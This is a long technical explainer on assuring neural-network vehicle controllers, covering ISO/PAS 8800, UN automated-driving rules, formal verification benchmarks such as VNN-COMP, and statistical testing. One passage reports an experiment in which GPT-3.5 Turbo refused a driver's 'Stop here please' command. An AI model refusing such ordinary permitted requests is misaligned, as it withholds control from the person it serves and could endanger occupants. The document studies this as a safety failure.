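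Abbaspour and colleagues list familiar methods for the safety analysis, such as fault trees and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). In STPA, engineers consider how each command could be unsafe, for example because the controller issues it too late or ends it too soon, and then search for causes. In conventional software, they may trace the cause to a line of code. For version B, they will more often trace it to a gap in the data, such as too few recordings of dark obstacles at dusk. They then need to add data and retrain, which can have side effects.

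ISO/PAS 8800 also requires manufacturers to collect field data after release, periodically re-evaluate their safety argument and respond to unacceptable risks. If they modify the AI system, they need to approve it again before it goes back on the road. According to a UN working paper summarised by the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, safety systems under vehicle regulations do not learn in the field, and retraining produces a new version that needs new validation and assessment.

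Ullrich and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for developers who start from a general-purpose network and train it further for their own task. This training changes the weights, which makes any earlier validation obsolete. They also oppose letting each vehicle learn by itself, because the vehicle's safety would then depend on how its owner uses it. They prefer regular retraining outside the vehicle and compare the updates to Germany's periodic technical inspections.

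### What remains of ISO 26262

In its original project proposal, *Road Vehicles -- Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, BSI promised to address any gaps in ISO 26262 that concern AI components and the qualification of development tools. ISO/PAS 8800 now has a clause on how far developers can rely on the software frameworks they use for training, and its Annex C analyses the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning.

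ISO 26262 remains sufficient for some AI technologies, which ISO equates with Class I of TR 5469. In other projects, developers have to divide the system between ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) makes this division the first step and assigns the overall AI system and its models to ISO/PAS 8800. For version B, ISO 26262 would still cover the processor, the memory and the brakes, and ISO/PAS 8800 would cover the trained network.

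Developers need to identify software units for the unit tests in ISO 26262, and Annex F of ISO/PAS 8800 is about identifying them in systems based on neural networks. If developers treat each layer as a unit, they have no safety requirement to test it against, but they can still compare its outputs on the vehicle's computer and the training computer. This would reveal an error in converting the network, but not a bad weight, which would give the same wrong result on both computers. Annex F is informative, so it contains guidance and no requirements.

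### Why ISO/PAS 8800 relies on a project-specific argument

ISO acknowledges in its introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would achieve an acceptably low remaining risk, because AI has a wide range of applications and the technology is developing rapidly. The specification therefore focuses on principles developers can use to write an assurance argument for their own project.

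Lack of experience probably matters at least as much as those reasons. The methods in ISO 26262 are based on decades of experience with conventional software, and nobody has comparable experience with networks that use camera images to control braking.

This changes the assessor's work. Under ISO 26262, an assessor can check that the developers used the methods listed for the relevant ASIL and ask for reasons where they did not. The safety case is also mandatory and requires judgement, but the lists provide a minimum. A developer can meet every requirement of ISO/PAS 8800 and still leave open whether the risk is low enough. For version B, the assessor has to decide whether one missed obstacle in 10,000 is acceptable, whether the recordings represent the roads where people will drive, and whether the test labels are independent of the training labels. An assessor of conventional software may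 not know enough about statistics and machine learning to answer these questions.

Two competent assessors can now reach different decisions on the same evidence, and a manufacturer might look for the more lenient assessor. A fixed list of methods would make decisions more uniform, but it would create unjustified confidence if nobody knew whether those methods were enough. In the example of the mistimed labels, the developers could complete any ordinary list of tests and the vehicle would still brake 3 m too late. If they have to argue that the vehicle is safe, they must at least state that the labels are correct, and an assessor can then ask how they know.

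The American standard UL 4600, for evaluating autonomous products, also relies on a safety case and sets goals instead of prescribing methods. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* reports that UL 4600 names problems of deep networks, such as their vulnerability to small, deliberate changes in the input, and requires rigorous justification of safety claims. The paper considers ISO/PAS 8800 the most comprehensive guidance on machine learning, but concludes that even together the standards do not cover all the weaknesses of deep networks. Ullrich and colleagues support safety cases like those in UL 4600, but think the industry also needs a new type of integrity level for AI, which is still only a concept.

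ISO/TS 5083 covers the design, verification and validation of complete automated driving systems. Its Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800, the AI specification, to these systems. ISO/TS 5083 was still a draft when ISO published ISO/PAS 8800.

### Language models and value alignment

ISO/PAS 8800 covers machine learning in general, not particular methods. Feakins and colleagues examined how well it serves a manufacturer that wants to use a large language model to control a vehicle. They concentrated on value alignment, which the specification defines as behaviour in line with human values and what people expect of the system. They found that the specification has only a few short sections on value alignment.

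The specification suggests several measures, including adversarial testing, an ethical framework, a specification of values, and reward modelling, in which developers train the model with scores that reflect human preferences. A carmaker that buys a finished model can hardly do reward modelling, because it is part of the model's original training. In practice, specifying values often means writing instructions into the model's prompt, which Feakins and colleagues consider untested for safety-critical use. They drew up a safety argument for a language model that steers a vehicle, but had to mark several parts as incomplete, including the runtime monitor.

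Feakins and colleagues also tested Talk2Drive, an open-source system in which a language model receives the driver's transcribed speech and chooses a prepared script to control the vehicle. They spoke 30 commands to the system with each of four models. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the fastest, averaging 1.83 s from speech to action. A vehicle at 15 m/s covers about 27 m in that time, which is more than its stopping distance of 18.75 m. With Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the slowest response took 105 s, in which the vehicle would travel almost 1.6 km at the same speed. They acknowledge that faster models could reduce these delays, and they treat latency as an ordinary engineering problem under ISO 21448.

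In a different kind of failure, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused to help when the driver said "Stop here please". The other three models, all much newer, chose to stop, as did the simple keyword rules that the experiment used for comparison. Feakins and colleagues classify the refusal as a failure of value alignment. It does go against what people expect of the system, but a manufacturer can deal with it without better guidance on human values. Engineers could treat it as a functional insufficiency and require that a request to stop always reaches the brakes without passing through the model.

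The same keyword rules respond to "Please speed up" with a lane change to the left, so they are a poor standard of correctness. The models' outputs matched the rules on 57% to 70% of the commands, and Feakins and colleagues rightly do not present these figures as accuracy. With 30 commands per model, the experiment can show that such failures occur but not how often. Their criticism that ISO/PAS 8800 has only short sections on value alignment does not depend on the experiment.

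### The next editions

A revision could expand those sections. ISO lists ISO/PAS 8800 as "to be revised", less than two years after publication. ISO allows a publicly available specification to remain valid for at most six years, so it must convert this one into another kind of document or withdraw it by the end of 2030. In 2026, developers still use the 2018 second edition of ISO 26262, as do Abbaspour and colleagues in their analysis. Until a later edition covers AI, developers have to combine the 2018 text with ISO/PAS 8800.

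### The UN regulation on automated driving systems

Standards are voluntary, but in many countries a manufacturer needs official approval to sell a vehicle. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle regulations voted for common rules on automated driving systems, which perform the entire driving task. The rules exclude assisted driving, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald. So they would not cover the hands-off function, or version B when used as an emergency brake in a car that a person drives.

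The forum held two votes because there are two treaties. Countries in a 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals, and those that took part voted unanimously in favour. The United States, Canada and China, which do not belong to that agreement, were among 13 countries that voted to add the same rules to a 1998 agreement without mutual recognition.

The regulation under the 1958 agreement was not yet in force in early October 2026. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the 62 parties six months to object to the draft, provisionally numbered 185. Unless more than one fifth of them object, which means at least 13, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force on the same day, probably at the end of January 2027. *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), from the Emirati news agency WAM, underestimated the wait for this regulation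 at about a month.

According to WAM, manufacturers must have an audited safety management system that covers the driving system's whole life. They must show that their simulators and other test environments are credible, monitor and report how the vehicles perform after sale, and fit a device that records safety-relevant data. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems Current State of Play* (2026) adds that manufacturers must submit a safety case, with claims, arguments and evidence, to demonstrate that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. An approval authority or a designated assessor reviews the safety case.

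The approach resembles that of ISO/PAS 8800. In a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explains that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. The assessment again depends heavily on the reviewer's judgement. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes draft guidance that should make this judgement more uniform. In a paper of 1 October 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, Britain points out that the regulation still lacks provisions for assessing some of its requirements.

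China is also introducing a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026, for systems that drive without constant human supervision. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

Britain and its approval authority have also begun to consider separate approvals for driving systems that a supplier sells to several carmakers. This would avoid repeated assessments, but they warn in their paper of 5 October that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. Suppliers can already withhold information from a carmaker that buys a trained network.

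End-to-end systems are also a subject for the next phase of the UN's work. In a paper of 3 October, Japan lists three concerns: people have little insight into how such a system decides, its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and investigators may be unable to find the cause of an accident. Japan proposes to discuss these issues before deciding whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements. If the vehicle has stored the frames, investigators should be able to reproduce an accident involving version B, because a network with fixed weights gives the same command for the same frames. They could then confirm that the network braked too late, but they would still have to find out why.

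## Proving that a network obeys a constraint

The braking constraint covers infinitely many pairs of gap and speed, so engineers cannot establish it by trying the pairs one at a time. A mathematical proof can cover all of them at once. Zhang and Li note that IEC 61508 highly recommends formal methods, which include such proofs, at high SILs. For a trained network F, the usual question is:

for every input x in the set X, does the output F(x) lie in the set Y?

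For version A, X contains every permitted pair with h ≤ 0, and Y contains only the command for full braking. A verifier is a program that tries to answer this question. It can return a proof, return a counterexample (an input in X whose output lies outside Y), or run out of time. A verifier is sound if it reports a proof only when the statement is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds a proof or a counterexample.

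### A proof with two units

Let x₁ and x₂ be two inputs between 0 and 1, and let a network of two ReLU units compute

y = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁)

Suppose the constraint is y ≤ 1.5. The simplest approach is interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, and so does x₂ − x₁. Each unit's output therefore lies between 0 and 1, and the sum lies between 0 and 2. Since 2 is greater than 1.5, this doesn't prove the constraint. The range is too wide because interval arithmetic treats the two units as independent, although at least one of them is zero for any input.

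Splitting the problem into two cases solves this. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second unit is zero and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ < x₂, the first unit is zero and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. Every input belongs to one of the two cases, so y never exceeds 1 and therefore stays below 1.5.

The same method works for the three-unit braking controller without the constant 25/24. It conforms if its braking point b(v) is at least v²/12 at every speed from 0 to 30 m/s. Two of its units switch on at 10 and 20 m/s, which splits the speeds into three ranges. Within each range, b(v) is a straight line and v²/12 curves upwards, so the difference b(v) − v²/12 is smallest at one end of the range. It is therefore enough to check 0, 10, 20 and 30 m/s, and the difference is exactly zero at all four. The controller therefore brakes in time at every speed from 0 to 30 m/s, including untested ones. The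 version with the constant does not conform, and a gap of 8 m at 10 m/s is a counterexample.

### Bounds, branches and solvers

The number of cases grows quickly with the number of units, so verifiers first look for better bounds. In linear bound propagation, they enclose each ReLU unit between straight lines. If the sum z going into a unit lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then

max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

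For l = −1 and u = 1, the right-hand side is (z + 1)/2. In the example with two units, this gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, so the constraint follows without any splitting. Linear bounds record how each unit depends on the inputs, which intervals do not. In larger networks, linear bounds are still too loose for many proofs, because every undecided unit (one whose sum may be positive or negative) adds some error, and later layers can magnify it.

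Branch and bound combines the two ideas. The verifier calculates bounds for the whole input set. If they are inconclusive, it splits the range of one input, or the sign of one undecided unit, and calculates new bounds for each part. It discards every part in which the constraint already holds and splits the others again. The choice of split strongly affects how long this takes. Davis (2026) studied a lookahead strategy, in which the verifier examines the consequences of possible splits before choosing one, and found consistent speedups in two existing verifiers.

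Engineers can also hand the problem to a general-purpose solver. For each undecided unit with output a, they introduce a variable δ that is either 0 or 1, together with four conditions:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ uδ, a ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

These conditions force a = z when δ = 1 and a = 0 when δ = 0. Everything else in the network is linear, so the solver can search for values that break the constraint. If none exist, the constraint is proven. Other solvers use methods from logic and record which combinations of choices led to a contradiction, to avoid trying them again.

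The standard format for verification problems can also be an obstacle. For a long time it could express little more than a lower and an upper limit for each input, but the condition h ≤ 0 has a curved edge because d ≤ v²/12 contains a square. Engineers can still use the format by dividing the speeds into strips. For speeds from 14 to 15 m/s, they require full braking at every gap up to 18.75 m, although 16.33 m would be enough at 14 m/s. Strips 0.1 m/s wide reduce this excess from about 2.4 m to 0.25 m, but covering all speeds then takes 300 strips. A new version of the format, released in 2026, can express nonlinear conditions directly.

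### Why no method is fast on every network

With k undecided units, there are up to 2ᵏ combinations of signs, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for a network with 300 units. Verifiers rarely need to check nearly that many, because many units have the same sign throughout the input set and good bounds rule out large groups of combinations at once. But probably no method avoids this exponential growth for all networks, because the problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network, but finding one can be as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

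A logic puzzle turned into a network shows why. The puzzle asks for true or false values for some variables that satisfy a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU unit can represent this clause:

max(0, x₂ − x₁ − x₃)

The unit outputs 1 if the values violate the clause and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the units for all clauses from 1 gives an output y₁ that equals 1 only if the values satisfy every clause. The inputs of a network can also take values between 0 and 1, so each variable needs two more units, which compute

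max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1)

This is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. Its sum over all variables is a second output, y₂. An input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 is then a solution to the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every network could solve every such puzzle quickly, which nobody has managed in decades of trying.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 100 networks built on this principle, with up to 100 variables. Half of the puzzles had solutions. Three verifiers settled all 100. Another, PyRAT, found a solution to every solvable puzzle but proved only 9 of the other 50 unsolvable within the time limit. Because the problem is NP-complete, nobody can promise in advance that a proof about a particular braking network will finish before the project deadline, though it may still be possible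 to verify that network.

### ACAS Xu and the growth of verification

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) explains that the original design looks up its advice in tables of more than 2 GB, too large for older aircraft computers. An alternative design replaces the tables with 45 networks that together take up about 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers. It takes five inputs, such as the distance and angle to the other aircraft, and has five outputs, one for each possible advisory.

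In 2017, Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a solver that splits ReLU units into cases only when it has to, and used it to check ten properties of these networks. For example, a network must not report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 problems. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2025 competition, three verifiers solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, and one of them, nnenum, solved some in less than two seconds. The properties held in 139 problems and failed in 47.

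Engineers can now run such checks without a research group. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* (2026) describes how to run them in a commercial engineering package with α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP in 2025 and 2026.

The competition has moved far beyond ACAS Xu. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 553 networks and 3,618 problems, and the largest network has 138 million parameters. In the main track of 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of 2,699 problems, or 95%, by finding either a proof or a counterexample. That share is flattering, because 1,080 of the problems concern sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters. Without them it is 92%, and it varies widely between sets of problems:

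| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| Image classifiers, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| Image classifier, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| Image classifier, VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is evidently a weak predictor of how hard a proof will be. Some of the VGGNet problems change only one pixel of an image, so most units are hardly affected. The problems for vision transformers and CIFAR-100 are harder partly because their proposers, who also develop α,β-CROWN, removed the ones that simple bounds could settle. The table is therefore a poor guide to the share of problems a carmaker could solve. That share would depend more on the size of the input region each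 proof must cover and the number of units undecided within it.

### False proofs and rounding errors

An assessor who accepts a proof also has to trust the verifier. In the competition, a wrong answer costs 150 points and a correct one earns 10, so one error cancels 15 correct answers. Errors still happen. The organisers scored the 2025 main track in two ways. In one, a counterexample had to break the constraint exactly when they ran the network on their own computer. In the other, they allowed a deviation of up to 10⁻⁶. The number of wrong answers, which includes missing counterexamples, depended heavily on this choice:

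| Verifier | No tolerance | Tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

SobolBox accounts for most of the errors, and its developer describes its positive results as unsound. It samples many inputs, refines the most extreme outputs it finds, and, if none of them break the constraint, reports that the constraint holds. This is a good way to search for counterexamples, but it doesn't prove that none exist.

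NNV's 19 errors came from the CIFAR-100 classifiers. It reported proofs for 190 of the 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29. These add up to 219, so the two verifiers must have contradicted each other on at least 19 problems. Both still received full credit under the scoring with no tolerance, and NNV came first on this set. NNV has a mode for large networks that offers only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the difference.

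One set of 50 problems tests soundness directly. Its designers hid a counterexample in every network, so any reported proof is almost certainly wrong. NeuralSAT reported 12 proofs and CORA reported 18. The false proofs earned points under scoring with no tolerance.

Small tolerances matter this much because verifiers usually treat arithmetic as exact, whereas computers round the results. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because that format cannot store 100,000,001. Subtracting first gives 1. A graphics processor and a conventional processor may add a unit's inputs in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a constraint on one machine and satisfied it on another.

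Adding a margin solves the rounding problem for the braking controller. The version without the constant 25/24 has no slack at 10 m/s, where a rounding error could move its braking point below 8.33 m by about a thousandth of a millimetre. The proof would then be false for the program in the vehicle, although the error would be harmless. Engineers can add 0.01 to b(v) and prove that the vehicle brakes at least 1 cm early. If they can also show that rounding never changes b(v) by more than 1 cm, the constraint also holds on the vehicle's computer. They have to do this for the network as it runs in the vehicle, after any conversion from the training software.

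A margin doesn't protect against rounding errors or bugs in the verifier itself. PyRAT allows for rounding in its calculations when it runs on a conventional processor, but faster versions on graphics processors generally don't. For the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues specified a single version of the software that checks counterexamples, and no longer let counterexamples that work only within a tolerance count against a proof. They call this a compromise, since results extremely close to the limit can still depend on the details of the arithmetic.

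A better safeguard would be for verifiers to output proofs that a much simpler program can check, which Kaulen and colleagues name as a long-term goal for the competition. Developers at Stony Brook University had an AI coding tool write the verifier that placed second in 2026. This took two months, and the result outperformed verifiers that research groups had developed for years. An assessor could not easily review all of its code, but that would hardly matter if a separate program checked its proofs.

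### From the command to the moving vehicle

Even if version A is correctly proven to command full braking whenever h ≤ 0, h can still fall below zero if the brakes respond late. At 15 m/s, the vehicle travels 1.5 m during a 0.1 s delay before braking starts, so it hits the obstacle at 4.2 m/s.

Clavière and colleagues model a further delay, because a controller runs at fixed intervals. It reads the state at the beginning of one period, and its command takes effect at the beginning of the next. Let the period be 0.1 s, with brakes that respond at once. If h is barely positive when the controller reads it, the controller does not command braking. It first reads a negative value 0.1 s later, and the brakes engage another 0.1 s after that. The vehicle has then lost 3 m. A safe command rule for constant speed is therefore

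brake fully if d ≤ v²/12 + 0.2v

At 15 m/s, this moves the braking point from 18.75 m to 21.75 m. If the vehicle can accelerate before it brakes, it needs a larger margin.

For this controller, an engineer can calculate the margin by hand. With more complicated motion, there may be no known rule for the network's output that would guarantee safety. Clavière and colleagues argue that safety requirements for systems with networks usually cannot be reduced to requirements on the network alone, so they verify the network and the physical system together. This closed-loop analysis, in which each command affects the next input, uses reachability. A program starts with a set of possible states and calculates a set guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach one period later. It repeats this for each following period and checks that no set contains an unsafe state.

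Suppose the gap is between 25 and 26 m and the speed is between 14 and 15 m/s. After 0.3 s without braking, the gap is between 20.5 and 21.8 m. At 15 m/s, the new rule requires braking at almost all of these gaps, but at 14 m/s it requires braking only once the gap has shrunk to 19.13 m, so the program has to consider both braking and not braking. If it treats gap and speed as independent, it will combine "not braking" with a speed of 15 m/s and a gap of 20.5 m, even though the controller would brake in that state. This can cause a false alarm, for the same reason that interval arithmetic failed in the example with two units. More precise methods keep track of which speeds go with which commands, but they require more calculation.

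Clavière and colleagues applied reachability analysis to ACAS Xu. The state has two variables for the relative position of the aircraft, one for their relative heading and two for their speeds. The aircraft with the controller flies at 700 feet per second and updates its turn rate once a second. The other flies straight at 600 feet per second and comes into sensor range at 8,000 feet. The proof has to show that the two never come within 500 feet of each other during the next 20 seconds. If they approach head-on and neither turns, they reach that distance in less than six seconds, so the one second between updates is about a sixth of the time available.

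The analysis covers every instant, including those between two updates. Clavière and colleagues criticise an earlier proof for checking only separate points in time, since aircraft could pass too close to each other between those points. Their own model also simplifies, assuming that both aircraft fly at the same altitude and at constant speed, and that only the aircraft controlled by the network can turn. A proof about the model applies to real encounters only as far as these assumptions hold.

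### Certificates that cover unlimited time

A reachability proof for 20 seconds covers only those 20 seconds, but a barrier certificate can cover unlimited time. It is a function B of the system's state such that every state with B ≥ 0 is safe, and a system in a state with B ≥ 0 still has B ≥ 0 one step later. A system that starts with B ≥ 0 therefore stays safe forever.

The slack h can itself be a barrier certificate for the braking vehicle. Suppose the controller runs every 0.1 s, its commands take effect immediately, and the vehicle cruises at constant speed when it isn't braking. The rule "brake if h ≤ 0" fails the second condition because a vehicle at 15 m/s with h = 0.5 m would keep cruising, and h would fall to −1 m before the controller ran again. The rule "brake if h ≤ 0.1v" satisfies the condition. If h is above 0.1v, one period of cruising cannot bring it below zero, and if h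 is between zero and 0.1v, full braking keeps it constant.

For most systems, nobody can write down a suitable function. Developers therefore train a second network to serve as the certificate and ask a verifier to check its conditions. Both conditions have the form "for every state", so the usual methods apply. (The same kind of function can also help a safety filter override dangerous commands during operation.)

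The competition includes a set of such problems called cersyve, based on control tasks with two to six state variables. Each problem combines the certificate, the controller and a model of the system's motion into a single network whose two outputs correspond to the two conditions. Each task comes with a certificate from before fine-tuning and one from after. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved all 12 problems, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. Developers can add the counterexamples to the training data, train the certificate further and try to verify it again.

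A Lyapunov certificate shows that a system settles at a target, such as a drone returning to its hovering position. It is a function V that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and that decreases as the system moves. Kaulen and colleagues describe 80 problems of this kind for a quadrotor with six state variables that moves in a vertical plane. In 2025, α,β-CROWN was the only verifier to attempt them, and it proved 68 and found counterexamples to the other 12. A quadrotor's equations contain sines and cosines, which many verifiers have difficulty handling, so the problems replace the equations with a small ReLU network trained to approximate the motion. The proofs therefore apply to this approximation. To extend them to the real quadrotor, engineers would have to bound the approximation error and show that V decreases despite it.

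A certificate over six variables has to hold throughout the state space. Image classifiers in the same competition have thousands of inputs, but each image problem covers only a tiny region around one picture. Dividing each of six variables into ten ranges gives a million boxes, and doing the same with 12 variables gives a trillion. Branch and bound can use large boxes where the proof is easy, which delays this growth but doesn't remove it.

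### What a proof about pixels covers

Version B takes in camera images, and the first difficulty is writing down X, because of the grounding problem. Most proofs about image networks replace X with a single image and all the variations of it in which each pixel value changes by at most a small amount ε. For the vision transformers in the competition, ε is 1/255 of the brightness range, or one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

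This set is very different from "all scenes with an obstacle 20 m ahead". Suppose a dark obstacle has a brightness of 50 and the road behind it has a brightness of 200. If the obstacle moves sideways by one pixel, the pixels along its edges change by 150 steps, but the proof allows only one. Moving closer has a similar effect, because with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an obstacle 2 m wide spans 100 pixels at 20 m and 101 pixels at 19.8 m. A proof for the picture taken at 20 m therefore does not cover the picture taken 20 cm further on, or one of a light-coloured obstacle in the same place. The set also contains many noise patterns that no camera is likely to record.

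Such proofs also usually show only that the output stays the same. If version B fails to brake for the original picture, a verifier may prove that it fails to brake for all the neighbouring pictures too.

Robustness checks can still expose weaknesses that an average score hides. Kaulen and colleagues include three networks that recognise traffic signs, with accuracies of 82% to 96% on German signs. The test problems allowed pixel values to change by between 1 and 15. The verifier α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 43 of the 45 problems and a proof in none. Engineers therefore have good reason to examine these networks more closely, even though most of the altered images would not appear on a real road.

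### Rendering scenes and generating them

A more meaningful set of images can be calculated from the scene. In one approach, researchers measure a real place in three dimensions and use geometry to work out what a camera would record from each position. The MetaRoom problems in the competition do this for indoor scenes, with networks that assign one of 20 labels to an object. A verifier must prove that the label stays correct when the camera moves slightly, or find a counterexample. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved this for 94 of 100 problems and found counterexamples for 5.

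The movements are extremely small, though. Kaulen and colleagues give an example of 0.01 mm, which a vehicle at 15 m/s covers in less than a millionth of a second. If each proof covers 0.01 mm on either side of a position, one metre of road would need 50,000 proofs, and they would cover only that one scene. The proofs also allow each pixel to vary independently between its lowest and highest calculated value, so they include combinations that no camera position would produce. These extra combinations don't make the proofs invalid, but they make it harder to prove the constraint for larger movements.

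Another set of problems is much closer to the braking example. Cai, Arjomandbigdeli and Bak of Stony Brook University trained two networks together. The generator takes five numbers and produces an image of the road with a vehicle ahead. One number is the distance to the vehicle, and the other four vary the surroundings. The discriminator takes an image, scores how real it looks and estimates the distance. The images are 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixels.

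For the proof, they connected the generator's output to the discriminator's input, making one large network that takes a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings and produces an estimated distance. Each verification problem limits the five inputs to small ranges and requires the estimate to stay within a slightly larger range around the same distance. For example, if the distance lies between 19.5 and 20.5 m, the estimate might have to lie between 19 and 21 m. A verifier can work with this statement because the pixels are now intermediate values and X is a simple set defined by ranges on five numbers.

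Three verifiers solved all 21 problems in 2025, finding 9 proofs and 12 counterexamples, even though the combined networks have up to 68 million parameters. The networks have only five inputs, each confined to a small range, which probably helped a great deal.

Neither result is easy to interpret. A counterexample may mean that the discriminator misjudged the distance, but the generator may also have drawn the vehicle at the wrong size. A proof can succeed even when both networks make the same error. If the generator draws a vehicle at 25 m when the requested distance is 20 m, and the discriminator has learned to estimate 20 m from such pictures, the estimate matches the request. This is a realistic concern because the two networks were trained together. To use the method for version B, engineers would need to replace the discriminator with the separately trained braking network and check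 the generator against real measurements.

The proofs would also have to cover the whole range of use. If each proof covered a tenth of the range of each input, 100,000 proofs would cover all combinations. A larger problem is the assumption that for every real scene with an obstacle at 20 m, some setting of the four remaining numbers produces an image similar enough for the network to give the same command. Four numbers might represent brightness, the colour of the vehicle ahead and a few other features, but probably not also low sun, a dirty lens and a polished tanker that reflects the road. No verifier can prove this assumption, because it is about the world outside the generator. Engineers can only test it by comparing generated images with recordings. For version B, the generator would also have to produce several frames whose changes match the vehicle's speed.

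### Perception contracts

A proof about the closed loop does not have to include the camera network itself. Engineers can instead assume a limit on its errors, called a perception contract. The earlier braking rule with a 1 m margin relied on such a contract, namely that the measured gap is always within 1 m of the true one. Engineers can then prove, without any images, that the rule

brake fully if measured gap ≤ v²/12 + 0.2v + 1

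keeps h at or above zero, given the delays described earlier. The contract needs separate evidence, such as lidar measurements from many drives or a proof with a generator. If it fails even once, the proof no longer applies to that moment.

The competition contains a similar arrangement for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using a camera. A generator turns the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers for the surroundings into an image, and a controller turns the image into a steering command. The two numbers for the surroundings may vary only between −0.8 and 0.8, so the results cover nothing outside that range. The verifiers had to show that within each small region of states, the command stays close to a simple linear formula:

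Ax + b + lower margin ≤ command ≤ Ax + b + upper margin

Here x is the aircraft's state, and the matrix A and vector b differ from region to region. Six verifiers solved all 60 problems in 2025, proving 59 and finding a counterexample to the other. Engineers can then use the formula and its margins in place of the two networks in a reachability analysis, which makes the analysis much easier.

Version B has no measured gap, so a contract about its behaviour would have to specify that it commands full braking whenever d ≤ v²/12 + 0.2v, which is the constraint the engineers set out to prove.

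### Whether proof will scale

One view is that proof suits small controllers with a few measured inputs and should be limited to them. ACAS Xu, version A and the control tasks with up to six state variables fit this description. For cameras, the proofs cover either tiny changes to single pictures or the output of a generator. Current types of network are also hard to verify. The proposers of the competition's vision transformers simplified them to two or three layers for verification, and these networks classify about 60% of images correctly in a ten-class task on which ordinary networks exceed 90%.

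Others expect proof to reach much larger systems because developers can train networks to be easier to verify. Ordinary training reduces the error at each example, while training with interval bounds reduces an upper limit on the error over a small region around each example. This favours weights for which simple bounds are tight enough. The quadrotor's controller and certificate came from a related method that uses branch and bound during training.

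The evidence that training can make networks easier to verify is mixed so far. The CORA team proposed 180 problems for nine image classifiers, six of them trained with methods meant to ease verification. With about 30 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN left only 27 unsolved. However, it found counterexamples to 131 of the constraints and proved just 22. Kaulen and colleagues do not break these figures down by training method, so the results don't show how much the special training helped.

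Verifying the ACAS Xu networks now takes seconds instead of days, so it would be unwise to treat today's limits on network size as permanent. For version A, the optimistic view is already close to correct, since a developer can choose a small network, train it with a margin and prove that it conforms. Training version B to be verifiable makes the calculation easier, but it doesn't make the generator any more faithful to real road scenes. A better generator would describe more of those scenes, but it would need more inputs for lighting, weather and objects, and each one enlarges the set that the proof has to cover.

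Developers who need a camera therefore have a strong reason to choose the modular design, because they can cover the braking rule and the vehicle with a proof and focus their testing on the perception contract.

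## What testing and driven distance can show

To test the perception contract, engineers can drive a vehicle with a lidar and count how often the measured gap is more than 1 m off. For version B, they can only count how often it brakes too late. Both tests give a count of failures over the hours driven, and a good controller may have none.

### Three divided by the hours

Suppose a controller fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it gets through T hours without a failure is

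e^(−λT)

A controller that fails at a constant rate of λ = 3/T per hour has a probability of e⁻³, or about 5%, of completing a T-hour test without a failure. At higher rates, the probability is lower. After T hours without a failure, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/T.

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁸ per hour takes about 3 × 10⁸ hours of driving without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles driving nonstop would need 34 years. If one failure occurred, the total would rise to 4.7 × 10⁸ hours, or 54 years.

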